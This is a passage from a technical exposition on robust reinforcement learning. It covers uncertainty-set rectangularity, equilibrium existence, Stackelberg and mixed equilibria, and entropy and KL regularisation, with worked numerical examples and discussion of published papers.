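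A simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples shows the effect. The process starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and only the first reward counts (γ = 0). In A, the best action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1 − p and 1 otherwise. In B, a safe action gives 1, while a risky action gives 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The adversary chooses a single p from 0 to 1 for both states.

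A high p hurts the policy player in A, while a low p hurts it in B if it gambles. By gambling half the time in B, the policy player earns 1.25 on average whatever p is. If we replace the set with a rectangular one, the adversary can set p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B. The best policy then always plays safe in B and guarantees a return of 1. Its worst-case return is also 1 under the original rule, so ignoring the link lowers the guaranteed return by a fifth, from 1.25 to 1.

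This example has an equilibrium even though its uncertainty set is not rectangular. With γ = 0 the return is linear in each player's choice, so Sion's theorem applies, and p = 0.5 forms an equilibrium with the half-gambling policy. So rectangularity is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. However, the example has no single policy that is optimal from every start, since the safe action is optimal when the process always starts in B. Grand-Clément proves that, among compact convex uncertainty sets with at least two states and two actions, only s-rectangular ones guarantee such a policy for all rewards and discount factors.

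### Can linked errors keep the theorem?

One compromise is to use r-rectangular sets, which Joel Goh and colleagues introduced for a healthcare application. Goh and colleagues showed how to evaluate a given policy over such a set, and Goyal and Grand-Clement showed how to compute an optimal one. Each row of transition probabilities is a weighted average of r underlying distributions, called factors:

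P(·|s,a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a)wᵢ.

The weights uᵢ(s,a) are fixed, nonnegative and sum to 1. The adversary chooses each factor wᵢ from its own compact convex set, independently of the other factors. Several states can share a factor, so changing it affects all of them. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the two values are equal, an equilibrium exists, and the optimal policy can be stationary and deterministic.

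If rewards do not depend on the next state, the adversary does the most damage from every state by making low-value next states more likely, so the same choice of a shared factor is worst everywhere. The earlier two-state process violates this condition because it pays 1 for staying in the same state. From the first state, the worst outcome is a move to the second, and from the second it is a move to the first, so no single value of the shared probability is worst from both.

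*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) characterises all the uncertainty sets for which a Bellman-type equation gives the correct worst-case return of every stationary policy. The test assigns each state its own linear cost on the transitions out of it, and a set passes if one kernel in it minimises all these costs at once. The only compact convex sets that pass for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors are s-rectangular.

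If rewards do not depend on the next state, a weaker test is enough, in which the costs in different states all come from one common vector of next-state values, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. For any compact convex set that passes, the max-min and min-max values are equal and a stationary optimal policy exists, so an equilibrium exists. The r-rectangular sets pass, as do several other non-rectangular sets identified in the paper.

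But the same result weakens the case for using these sets to avoid caution. For every stationary policy, the worst-case return over a set that passes is the same as over the smallest s-rectangular set containing it, so the links between states have no effect on the evaluation. Goyal and Grand-Clement reported better worst-case and average performance from their r-rectangular policies than from s-rectangular ones in two numerical examples. But their rewards do not depend on the next state, so they were in effect comparing two rectangular sets of different shapes, and the links can't explain the improvement.

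### What rectangularity buys

The main benefit is computational. Evaluating even one fixed policy can be NP-hard for general convex sets, but for compact convex s-rectangular sets, each application of T shrinks the error by a factor of γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting guess of zero, Grand-Clément's bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 in every state after 70 applications when γ = 0.9, and after 922 when γ = 0.99. The policy computed from such an estimate can fall short of optimal by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the estimate's error, which is 0.18 when γ = 0.9 and the error is 0.01.

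Each round requires solving a small game in every state. With sa-rectangular sets, this reduces to minimising once for each action and comparing the results, but in the three-state example the guarantee fell from 2.37 to 1.42. An s-rectangular set drops only the links between states and keeps those between actions within a state, so it is usually less cautious than an sa-rectangular set when errors affect several actions together.

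None of these results covers an arbitrary neural-network model. The network shares its weights between states, so the adversary's set of kernels may not be rectangular. The set may also not be convex, because the average of two kernels the network can produce may be a kernel it cannot produce. The theorem does apply if the states and actions are finite and the set of kernels the network can produce is compact, convex and s-rectangular, because every kernel in the equilibrium argument then corresponds to some choice of weights.

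## What happens when no equilibrium exists?

When the conditions of the existence theorem don't hold, a game may have no equilibrium, but an optimal policy may still exist. Grand-Clément proves that if policies may depend on the whole history, some policy attains the best possible worst-case return, whatever the uncertainty set. If the set is compact, every policy also has a worst-case kernel. But the optimal policy may not be a best response to any of its worst-case kernels, and then the equilibrium gap cannot be used to certify that the policy is optimal.

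### A parameter with only two values

In the three-state example, suppose p must be 0 or 1, γ = 0.9, and policies are stationary. The return is then 4.74q, where q = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) is the probability of reaching the good state G.

If p = 1, the only best response is "always a₁", but the adversary then prefers p = 0. If p = 0, the only best response is "always a₂", but the adversary then prefers p = 1, so no pair of policy and p is an equilibrium.

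When the policy player commits first, the adversary can reduce q to the smaller of x and 1 − x. The policy player's best choice is therefore x = 1/2, which gives a max-min value of 2.37. When the adversary commits first, the policy player picks the matching action and reaches G every time, so the min-max value is 4.74. Every pair therefore has an equilibrium gap of at least 2.37.

The uncertainty set is compact and s-rectangular, so the only condition of the theorem it fails is convexity.

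### Two repairs with different values

One way to restore an equilibrium is to let the adversary choose any p from 0 to 1. The fair coin and p = 0.5 then form an equilibrium with value 2.37. The max-min value stays at 2.37 because the coin earns that much against every p. The min-max value falls from 4.74 to 2.37 because the adversary can now commit to p = 0.5.

The other repair keeps the two values but lets the adversary choose between them with a single coin toss before the process starts. The policy player knows the odds but not the result. For a stationary policy, this is no different from p = 0.5, and the expected return is again 2.37. A policy with memory can do much better, because the toss fixes p for the whole process and one visit to s₀ reveals it. With p = 0.5, each visit is like a new toss, so past visits reveal nothing about the next one.

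The policy described earlier, which learns p from its first visit, earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from that visit and 0.9³/(1 − 0.9²) = 3.84 from the later ones, for a total of 4.29. No policy can beat this against a fair toss, because any first action has an even chance of being wrong and no policy can do better on later visits than reach G every time. The learning policy also earns 4.29 whether p is 0 or 1, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the odds. The toss and the learning policy therefore form an equilibrium.

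| Adversary's choice of p | Policies | Max-min value | Min-max value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, fixed | Stationary | 2.37 | 4.74 |
| 0 or 1, fixed | With memory | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, fixed | Either kind | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| One random draw from 0 and 1 | Stationary | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| One random draw from 0 and 1 | With memory | 4.29 | 4.29 |

The second row shows that memory alone narrows the difference between the two values to 0.45. The remaining difference is the value lost because p is unknown at the first visit.

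The right repair depends on what p represents. If p is a fixed but unknown fact about the environment, learning it is worthwhile. A policy that sticks with the action that looks better after its first visit still guarantees a return of 2.37 for any p from 0 to 1, and its return is higher than the fair coin's at every p except 0.5, reaching 3.60 at p = 0.9. But if p can change between visits, an adversary can wait for this policy to settle on an action and then make that action fail every time, which leaves a return of 0.45, compared with 2.37 for the fair coin.

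Grand-Clément shows that a policy can ignore the history after enough steps and still be nearly optimal, because discounting makes the remaining rewards small. If rewards are between 0 and 1, his argument implies that the policy can do this after 66 steps when γ = 0.9, or 917 steps when γ = 0.99, with an error of at most 0.01.

### A parameter shared between states

A convex uncertainty set can also lack an equilibrium if the same parameter applies in several states. Consider a process with three steps, all controlled by one number p between 0 and 1. In the first step, the policy plays a₁ with probability x and a₂ otherwise. Action a₁ wins 1 with probability p, and a₂ wins 1 with probability 1 − p. The policy has no choice in the other two steps, which succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p. If both succeed, the policy receives a prize worth 3 after discounting. The return is

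J(x, p) = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p).

The last term multiplies probabilities from two different states. It makes J concave in p, so the adversary always does best at p = 0 or p = 1. As before, each player's best response gives the other a reason to switch, so no pair is an equilibrium. The max-min value is 0.5 and the min-max value is 1. Memory cannot help, because the policy's only decision comes at the start.

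If the adversary could set the probability separately in each state, it would choose 0.5 in the first step and make the second step fail. These choices and the fair coin would form an equilibrium with value 0.5. The game lacks an equilibrium only because the steps share one parameter.

In this example, drawing one of two models at random also gives a different expected return from using their average. If the adversary picks p = 0 or p = 1 with equal probability, every policy earns 0.5, because the prize is impossible in both models. Under the average model, p = 0.5, every policy earns 1.25.

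### Models with restricted outputs

A neural-network model's set of transition kernels may be neither rectangular nor convex. The return may also be nonconvex in the weights, because the transition probabilities depend nonlinearly on the weights and the return depends on products of these probabilities over many steps.

An equilibrium can fail to exist even in a one-step problem where the model has a single weight t between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy picks the first of two actions with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, and receives a reward of 1 if the action succeeds. If the model gives the actions success probabilities t² and (1 − t)², the expected return is xt² + (1 − x)(1 − t)². This is convex in t, so Sion's theorem applies, and x = t = 0.5 is an equilibrium with value 0.25. If the success probabilities are instead 1 − t² and 1 − (1 − t)², the return is concave in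 t. There is then no equilibrium, because the max-min value is 0.5 and the min-max value is 0.75.

In both versions, the set of possible kernels is usually not convex, because the average of two possible kernels need not be possible. An equilibrium may still exist, but one has to examine the particular model to find out. An equilibrium may also fail to exist when the policy is restricted, for example when it cannot randomise.

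### Hard problems that do have equilibria

Even when an equilibrium exists, finding it may be impractical. The NP-hardness proof described earlier, about round trips on a map, allows only one action and hence only one policy. That policy and its worst-case kernel form an equilibrium, so the only hard part is finding the kernel.

The process earns 1 at each visit to the start of a map of n points. The adversary's transition probabilities must sum to 1 both out of and into each point, so the average time between visits to the start is at most n steps. For a given average, irregular visits give a higher discounted return than regular ones. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), or about 1.54 when n = 10 and γ = 0.9, and the adversary can reach this bound only if the map contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

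This difficulty arises because the limit on probabilities entering each point ties the adversary's choices together. The policy's choices have no such link, so finding the best policy for a fixed kernel is easy, even though, as Grand-Clément points out, the return depends on the policy and the kernel in similar ways. For sets where a Bellman-type equation does not work, Grand-Clément and colleagues mention approximation methods and algorithms designed for particular kinds of set.

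### Randomising over whole policies and models

The single coin toss is an example of a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses a probability distribution over complete policies or models and draws from it once. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such equilibria exist when both players have finitely many choices. Irving Glicksberg extended the result in 1952 to compact sets of choices with a continuous payoff. The discounted return is continuous in the policy and the kernel, so a mixed equilibrium exists for every compact uncertainty set, even if the set is neither convex nor rectangular. The same holds for neural-network models if the weights have fixed limits and the predictions change continuously with them.

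The policy player's guarantee holds against every model in the set. A policy's return against a distribution of models is the average of its returns against those models, so it cannot be lower than its return against the worst of them. Allowing the adversary to randomise therefore leaves the max-min value unchanged, and it can lower the min-max value but cannot raise it.

Drawing a whole policy at random can give a different return from randomising separately in each state. In the earlier five-state example, drawing either "always a₁" or "always a₂" returns 8.1, but randomising between the two actions in every state returns 4.05. The draw acts as a kind of memory because every later action must agree with it.

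Best responses also become harder to compute. When the model is drawn from a distribution, the policy player does not know which model was drawn and must infer it from experience, so the problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process. Grand-Clément cites results by Michael Littman and coauthors that finding good stationary policies is hard when part of the state is hidden, as the drawn model is here.

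### Growing a finite game

The set of all policies is usually too large to randomise over directly. The double oracle method starts with a few policies and a few models, finds a mixed equilibrium of this small game, and computes each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy from the full set of choices. It adds these responses to the small game and repeats until neither player can improve by more than a chosen tolerance.

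Suppose p can only be 0 or 1, and we start with "always a₁" and p = 1. The best responses soon add p = 0 and "always a₂", and the game restricted to these two policies and two values of p has value 2.37. If policies must be stationary, the method stops there. If they may use memory, the next best response plays a₁ first and then whichever action the first visit shows to be right. The method then adds a similar policy that starts with a₂, and an even mixture of these two memory-based policies guarantees 4.29.

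*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to plan ranger patrols against poachers. Rangers do not know exactly how attractive each part of a park is to poachers, so the adversary chooses these values from given ranges. The values stay fixed throughout the planning period, during which patrols can deter later poaching or push it into neighbouring areas.

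The policy player can minimise its largest possible regret instead of maximising its worst-case return. Regret is the difference between the return of the best policy for the actual parameters and the return of the policy in use. If the adversary commits to one parameter set, the policy player can respond with the best policy for it and have no regret. So unless a single policy is optimal for all parameters, the adversary must randomise for an equilibrium to exist, even when the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular.

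In the three-state example with p between 0.3 and 0.9, the stationary policy with the smallest maximum regret plays a₁ two-thirds of the time. Its regret is at most 1.26, compared with 1.89 for the fair-coin policy. But it guarantees a return of only 2.05, while the fair-coin policy guarantees 2.37. The adversary's equilibrium distribution puts probability 1/3 on p = 0.9 and 2/3 on p = 0.3.

MIRROR, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, computes both kinds of response by reinforcement learning. The adversary's response is harder to compute because measuring regret also requires the best policy for the new parameters. MIRROR trains the parameters and this policy together by giving the parameters to the policy network as an input. It also adds slightly altered copies of the parameters, along with policies trained for them, to widen the search.

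Xu and colleagues prove that in their setting MIRROR reaches an ε-optimal strategy after finitely many rounds. This guarantee concerns maximum regret, so it does not imply that the worst-case return is nearly optimal. In practice, MIRROR can stop too early if reinforcement learning fails to find a good response.

### Letting the policy commit first

A Stackelberg equilibrium keeps the order of moves instead of requiring both players to be content at once. The leader commits to a choice, knowing that the follower will see it and respond optimally. If the policy leads, a pair (π\*, θ\*) is a Stackelberg equilibrium when

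π\* maximises min over θ of J(π, θ), and θ\* minimises J(π\*, θ).

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, only the follower has to play a best response to the other player's choice. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the sets of policies and model parameters are both compact and the return is continuous, which includes the games above that have no Nash equilibrium.

With p restricted to 0 or 1 and stationary policies, the fair coin forms a Stackelberg equilibrium with either value of p when the policy leads. The fair coin is exactly optimal in the worst case, but pairing it with p = 1 does not prove this, because another policy could earn 4.74 against p = 1, which gives the pair an equilibrium gap of 2.37. If the adversary leads instead, one solution is p = 1 with "always a₁", a policy whose worst-case return is 0. A training method based on Stackelberg equilibria must therefore make the policy the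 leader.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) studies a Stackelberg game between two language models. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees the answer and writes an alternative. The follower tries to make several models of human preferences disagree about which answer is better, while the leader tries to keep them in agreement. For finite sets of prompts and answers, the paper proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists, and that it is unique if both players' objectives also penalize moving away from fixed reference policies.

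The uniqueness result does not carry over to adversarial environment models in general. The objective of Formenti and colleagues is convex in the policy of the leader, who minimises it, and concave in the policy of the follower, who maximises it, so their game also has an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The return in a Markov decision process need not have this convex-concave structure.

### Settling for a local equilibrium

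In a local equilibrium, neither player can gain by slightly changing its own choice. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) mentions local notions among the alternatives for problems where a full equilibrium may not exist. Local notions suit neural networks because training usually changes the weights in small steps.

A local equilibrium gives a correspondingly weak guarantee. In the three-step game with a prize of 3, "always a₁" and p = 1 form a local equilibrium with a return of 1, because the policy is a best response and lowering p slightly to 0.9 would raise the return to 1.17. But if the adversary sets p = 0, the return falls to 0, whereas the fair coin guarantees 0.5.

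A local equilibrium may not exist either. If the prize is worth 1 instead of 3, at least one player can gain from a small change at every pair of policy and model parameters.

### When the adversary can change only the rewards

More is known about adversaries that alter the rewards but not the transitions. Zeng and colleagues prove that superlevel sets, the sets of policies whose return is at least some level, are always connected. This means a continuous path joins any two policies in such a set without the return falling below that level. The theorem covers tabular policies, which store separate action probabilities for each state, and assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. It concerns the long-run average reward, but Zeng and colleagues say it extends easily to discounted returns.

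The path cannot simply average the action probabilities, as the five-state example showed. Instead, it weights each policy by how often that policy visits the state. Let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be the long-run shares of time that policies π₁ and π₂ spend in state s. For α between 0 and 1, the path is

π_α(a|s) = [αμ₁(s)π₁(a|s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)π₂(a|s)] / [αμ₁(s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)].

The state-action frequencies of π_α are then a weighted average of those of π₁ and π₂. Since the return is linear in these frequencies, the return of π_α is the same weighted average of the two policies' returns.

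The same idea, applied to discounted visits, works in the five-state example. The policy halfway between "always a₁" and "always a₂" randomises in s₀, but it plays a₁ in s₁, which only "always a₁" visits, and a₂ in s₂, which only "always a₂" visits. Its return is 8.1 instead of 4.05.

Connectedness leads to equal max-min and min-max values by the following argument. For any level below the min-max value, each reward function has some policy that earns at least that level. Because the return is linear in the rewards, any policy that reaches the level under a mixture of two reward functions must also reach it under at least one of them. If no policy reached the level under both, the successful policies would fall into two separate groups, one for each reward function. The set of successful policies is connected for every mixture, so it would have to jump from one group to the other as the mixture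 shifted gradually between the two reward functions. The set changes too gradually to jump, so some policy must reach the level under both.

Extending this argument to many reward functions requires a path that works for all of them at once. The path above works for all of them because visit frequencies do not depend on the rewards. Zeng and colleagues call this stronger property equiconnectedness and use it to prove that the two values are equal when the adversary chooses from a convex set of rewards.

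For tabular policies, the earlier argument from state-action frequencies already gives an equilibrium when the set of rewards is compact and convex. The theorem adds more for neural-network policies, whose return need not be concave in the weights. Zeng and colleagues prove that the superlevel sets of the return are also connected for a class of overparameterized networks, provided that each state has a distinct input. These networks end in a softmax layer, which gives every action a positive probability, so they can approach a deterministic policy but never reach it. If the only optimal policy is deterministic, the max-min and min-max values may therefore be equal even though only approximate equilibria exist.

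The proof does not extend to an adversary that changes the transitions. Visit frequencies depend on the kernel, so a path that protects the return under one kernel may not protect it under another. The return may also fail to be convex in the kernel, which alone can rule out an equilibrium. In the three-step game, the return is linear in x, so a straight path between any two policies protects the return for every p, but the game still has no equilibrium because the return is concave in p.

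## What does regularisation do to the equilibrium?

Most of the games so far restrict the adversary to a fixed set of kernels. Training methods often use regularisation instead, adding terms to the objective that discourage extreme choices. An entropy bonus rewards the policy player for randomising, and a penalty reduces the adversary's payoff for moving away from the learned model P̂. These terms can make the equilibrium unique and easier to compute, but they also change the game, so its equilibrium may be a poor solution to the original problem.

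The entropy of a policy in state s is H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), using natural logarithms. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, log|A|, if all |A| actions are equally likely. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from P̂ is KL(P‖P̂) = Σ P(s′) log[P(s′)/P̂(s′)]. It is zero when the two agree and infinite if P allows a next state that P̂ rules out. With entropy weight τ and model penalty weight λ, the regularised return is

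E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ + τ·H(π(·|sₜ)) + λ·KL(P(·|sₜ,aₜ)‖P̂(·|sₜ,aₜ)))].

The policy player maximises this sum and the adversary minimises it. A larger τ makes the policy more random, and a larger λ makes the adversary weaker, as before.

Here the penalty applies at every step, for the state-action pair the process has just visited, rather than once for the adversary's whole kernel as in the earlier example. The adversary can therefore solve its problem one pair at a time.

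### The adversary's best response

Let V(s′) be the regularised value of the next state. At a given state-action pair, the adversary chooses P to minimise

γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) + λ·KL(P‖P̂).

Define

P\*(s′) = P̂(s′) exp(−γV(s′)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ P̂(s′) exp(−γV(s′)/λ).

Solving this formula for γV(s′) and substituting the result turns the adversary's objective into

−λ log Z + λ·KL(P‖P\*).

The first term does not depend on P, and the second is zero only when P = P\*, so P\* is the unique best response. It is called an exponential tilt of P̂ because it shifts probability towards next states with low values. The minimum, −λ log Z, is a "soft minimum" of the discounted next values and lies between the lowest of them and their average under P̂.

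Suppose the learned model gives probability 0.9 to a next state worth 10 and 0.1 to one worth 0, with γ = 0.9. The tilt multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by exp(9/λ).

| λ | Probability of bad outcome | Discounted expected value | Penalty | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.10 | 8.10 | 0 | 8.10 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 8.02 | 0.04 | 8.06 |
| 9 | 0.23 | 6.91 | 0.66 | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 3.01 | 5.80 |

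The soft minimum is the sum of the two columns before it, up to rounding. The adversary's kernel approaches P̂ as λ grows, and the bad outcome becomes almost certain as λ shrinks towards zero. But the adversary cannot use a transition that has probability zero under P̂, whatever the value of λ, so this penalty does not protect against outcomes that are possible but have probability zero in the learned model.

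Like a return, λ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. If the good outcome were worth 1 instead of 10, λ = 9 would raise the probability of the bad outcome to only 0.11.

### A Bellman equation for both players

If the reward depends on the current state and action, the value of an action against the adversary's best response is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ log Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) exp(−γV(s′)/λ).

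A similar calculation for the policy player gives π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), a rule known as softmax, and the Bellman equation

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

When τ = 0, the right-hand side becomes the maximum of Q(s,a) over actions.

If two value functions differ by at most d in every state, switching from one to the other changes each term exp(−γV/λ) by a factor between exp(−γd/λ) and exp(γd/λ), so the average of these terms changes by a factor in the same range. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by λ then shows that Q changes by at most γd. The same reasoning, with τ in place of λ, shows that the right-hand side of the Bellman equation also changes by at most γd. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction, so exactly one value function V\* solves the equation.

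With finitely many states and actions, the softmax policy and the tilted kernel computed from V\* form an equilibrium. The one-step value is the expected next reward, including bonus and penalty, plus the expected γV\* at the next state. No policy can raise this value above V\* at the current state when the kernel is the tilted one, and no kernel can lower it below V\* when the policy is the softmax one. Adding up these inequalities over successive steps, as in the earlier existence proof, extends the two bounds to the whole return.

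If τ and λ are both positive, the equilibrium is also unique, apart from choices in states the process cannot reach. This is because equilibrium choices in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, as noted earlier, and here each player has only one best response. Without the entropy bonus, the value is still unique but the policy may not be, since if two actions tie for the highest Q, every mixture of them is optimal.

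The three-state example shows the effect of both terms. Let the learned model have p = 0.6, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.9, and suppose the policy has a choice only in s₀. The tilt lowers the chance of reaching the good state from 0.6 to 0.36 after a₁, and from 0.4 to 0.20 after a₂. With τ = 0, the best policy always plays a₁ and has a regularised value of 2.26, compared with its return of 2.84 under the learned model. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy plays a₁ 84% of the time.

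Because the regulariser now penalises the adversary separately for each state-action pair, the adversary can work against both actions at once, as with an sa-rectangular set. The fair-coin policy, which was the best hedge against a single p, has a regularised value of only 1.82 when τ = 0.

An entropy bonus can also be combined with a hard uncertainty set. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the Bellman operator is still a contraction and that the max-min and min-max values are equal for sa-rectangular sets, and for s-rectangular sets that are compact and convex. In the s-rectangular case, the bonus makes the adversary minimise Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) in each state, where Q depends on the transitions it chooses. This function is convex, so standard methods can minimise it efficiently.

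Regularisation also limits how far errors in the values can move the policy. If the value estimates and the solution of the adversary's problem have a combined error of e, no action probability is off by more than exp(2e/τ) − 1. For e = 0.01, this bound is 0.22 when τ = 0.1 and 6.4 when τ = 0.01. The second bound is uninformative because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

### The equilibrium theorem for ADV-0

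*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies the exponential tilt to self-driving cars. Its method, ADV-0, trains a driving policy against a generator of trajectories for the surrounding traffic. A generator trained on recorded traffic replaces P̂. The ideal adversary multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(−J/λ), where J is the driver's return, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

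The paper's equilibrium theorem covers the case τ = 0. Its proof uses the contraction argument to show that exact updates converge to a unique Nash equilibrium. However, the argument only guarantees a unique value, since different policies can have the same value when actions are tied.

The game in the theorem also differs somewhat from the one in ADV-0's training. In the theorem, the adversary chooses a new distribution of trajectories at every state, after seeing the driver's action, and incurs a penalty each time. In training, the generator produces trajectories for a whole scene from the road map and the initial traffic. ADV-0 also chooses from a finite sample of trajectories and estimates the driver's return with a quick geometric calculation, whereas the theorem assumes exact optimisation.

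The implementation also leaves the penalty out of the driver's reward. If the penalty is applied once per scene, regardless of what the driver does, the omission doesn't change the driver's best response. If it is applied at every step, the omission can change the best policy, because in a zero-sum game the adversary's penalty counts as a gain for the policy player. In the numerical case above with λ = 9, the gamble has a value of 7.57 with the penalty and 6.91 without it. Given a safe action with a value of 7.2, the policy player would therefore choose the gamble in the regularised game but the safe action if it ignored the penalty.

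The paper justifies the omission with a separate lower bound on the driver's return in real traffic. The bound equals the return against the adversary minus

√2·γV_max/(1 − γ) · √KL,

where V_max is the largest possible value and KL is the adversary's average divergence from the traffic generator it started from. With γ = 0.99 and V_max = 100, a divergence of only 0.01 makes the subtracted term 1,400, so the bound is far too loose to be informative. Its proof also assumes that real traffic behaves like the original generator, so it does not account for errors in that generator.

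### Can regularisation create an equilibrium?

A penalty on the adversary can produce an equilibrium in a game that had none. The earlier three-step game had no equilibrium because its return is concave in p:

J(x, p) = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p).

Suppose the learned model has p = 0.5 and the adversary minimises the return plus a one-time penalty of λ times the divergence of its p from 0.5. The second derivative of the return with respect to p is −6, and that of the penalty is at least 4λ. If λ is at least 1.5, their sum is convex in p and Sion's theorem applies. The fair coin and p = 0.5 then form an equilibrium with value 1.25.

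But the fair coin's worst-case return in the original game is still 0.5, reached when p is 0 or 1. The penalty creates an equilibrium by deterring the adversary from choosing those values, but p may still take them in the real environment.

An entropy bonus for the policy does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. In the three-state example with p restricted to 0 or 1, the softmax response to either value still favours the matching action, so the adversary does better by switching to the other value. The game with stationary policies therefore has no equilibrium for any finite τ.

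### The cost of the entropy bonus

Let L be the regularised return without the entropy bonus and L_τ the return with it. The discounted total of the entropy lies between 0 and log|A|/(1 − γ), so for every policy and kernel

L ≤ L_τ ≤ L + τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

Suppose a pair (π, P) has an equilibrium gap of ε in the game with the bonus. Removing the bonus cannot raise the highest return that any policy earns against P. It can lower the worst case of π by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). The gap is the difference between these two quantities, so in the game without the bonus it is at most

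ε + τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

The same upper bound applies to how far the policy's worst case falls short of the best possible worst case, with the penalty λ still in place. With two actions and γ = 0.9, keeping the extra term below 0.1 requires τ below about 0.014. With γ = 0.99, it requires τ below about 0.0014.

The actual gap can be much smaller than the bound. In the three-state example with λ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the exact equilibrium of the game with the bonus has a gap of 0.14 in the game without it, while the bound is 0.69.

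Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, prove a similar bound for a firm that must allocate limited stock over H periods. In each period the adversary sees the remaining stock and chooses a type of customer request, and the firm sees the request before deciding how to serve it. Even without regularisation, this game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Wang and colleagues add an entropy bonus for each player, both with weight α, and prove that the regularised equilibrium is unique at every reachable state. Since the game ends after H periods, they work backwards from the last period and don't need a contraction argument.

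If the firm has at most A actions and the adversary at most B request types, the two bonuses reduce the firm's guaranteed revenue by at most αH log(AB). In the paper's larger shop example, the firm chooses from up to 1,024 selections from ten products, faces six customer types over ten periods, and earns about 6.4. The bound is 87α, so α would have to be below about 0.0007 to guarantee a loss of less than 1%.

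Wang and colleagues also prove that their learning algorithm approaches the regularised equilibrium from any starting policies with finite parameters. The proof covers policies stored as tables and applies to the current policy, not just to an average of past ones. The proof requires the estimation error e to stay below α/(16H) at every reachable decision. The revenue lost to imperfect learning then eventually falls to at most 8He²/α.

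Lowering α reduces the loss from the bonuses but requires more accurate estimates. Under the theorem's accuracy condition, the eventual learning loss is at most α/(32H), which is tiny compared with the bound of αH log(AB) on the loss from the bonuses. Nearly all the loss allowed by the long-run guarantee therefore comes from the bonuses.

In an extension, the adversary instead incurs a penalty of α times its divergence from a forecast of customer requests. Its best response is again an exponential tilt, now of the forecast. If the target problem also includes this penalty, the firm's entropy bonus causes a suboptimality of at most αH log A. But the same α acts as both λ and τ, so raising it both weakens the adversary and makes the firm's policy more random.

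### Entropy as protection against wrong rewards

An entropy bonus also has its own adversarial interpretation. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) studies an objective that penalises a policy by τ·KL(π‖π₀) for departing from a reference policy π₀. If π₀ is uniform over actions, this penalty equals τ log|A| minus the entropy bonus, so the penalty and the bonus lead to the same optimal policy.

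They prove that the payment has the same effect as an imaginary adversary that subtracts an amount Δr(s,a) from each reward, subject in every state to

Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Δr(s,a)/τ) ≤ 1.

This adversary has to raise the reward of one action to lower the reward of another. Its best choice against π is Δr = τ log(π/π₀), which lowers the rewards of actions that π takes more often than π₀ does.

With a uniform π₀ and τ = 1, the best regularised policy for a single decision between two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 picks the first action 57% of the time. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.14 and raises the other's by 0.16, so both actions have a reward of 0.96 and the policy player is indifferent between them. Under any other reward change that the constraint allows, the policy's average reward is at least 0.96.

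This guarantee depends on measuring divergence from π₀. With an ordinary entropy bonus, the best policy is the same, but the objective is 1.65, which is higher than the reward for either action, so it cannot be a lower bound on the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues use this difference to explain why earlier work seemed to show that entropy-regularised policies were not robust even to the rewards they had trained on.

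The imaginary adversary changes only the rewards and leaves the transition probabilities fixed, so the guarantee does not cover errors in the learned transition kernel. The penalty λ addresses those errors.

### Penalty or radius?

Many robust methods let the adversary choose any kernel within a fixed divergence ρ of P̂ at each state-action pair, instead of charging it a penalty. Lagrangian duality, which replaces a limit with a price for using it up, connects the two. For fixed next values V,

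min over KL(P‖P̂) ≤ ρ of γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [−λ log Z − λρ],

where Z depends on λ as before, and at λ = 0 the expression −λ log Z takes its limiting value.

In the numerical case, a radius of ρ = 0.044 lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.2. With a penalty weight of λ = 11.1, the adversary chooses the same kernel. The soft minimum is then 7.69, and subtracting λρ = 0.49 gives 7.20, the worst discounted value within the radius.

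This match holds for one state-action pair and one set of next values. If the good outcome were worth 1 instead of 10, the same radius would correspond to λ = 1.11. With λ = 11.1, the probability of the bad outcome would rise only to about 0.11. A single λ therefore allows larger departures from the model where the next values differ more, even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. The next values also change as the policy improves, so a λ that matches a given radius early in training may not match it later. Wang and colleagues point out that fixed divergence limits in each state generally lead to a different penalty weight in each state, a case their learning guarantees do not cover.

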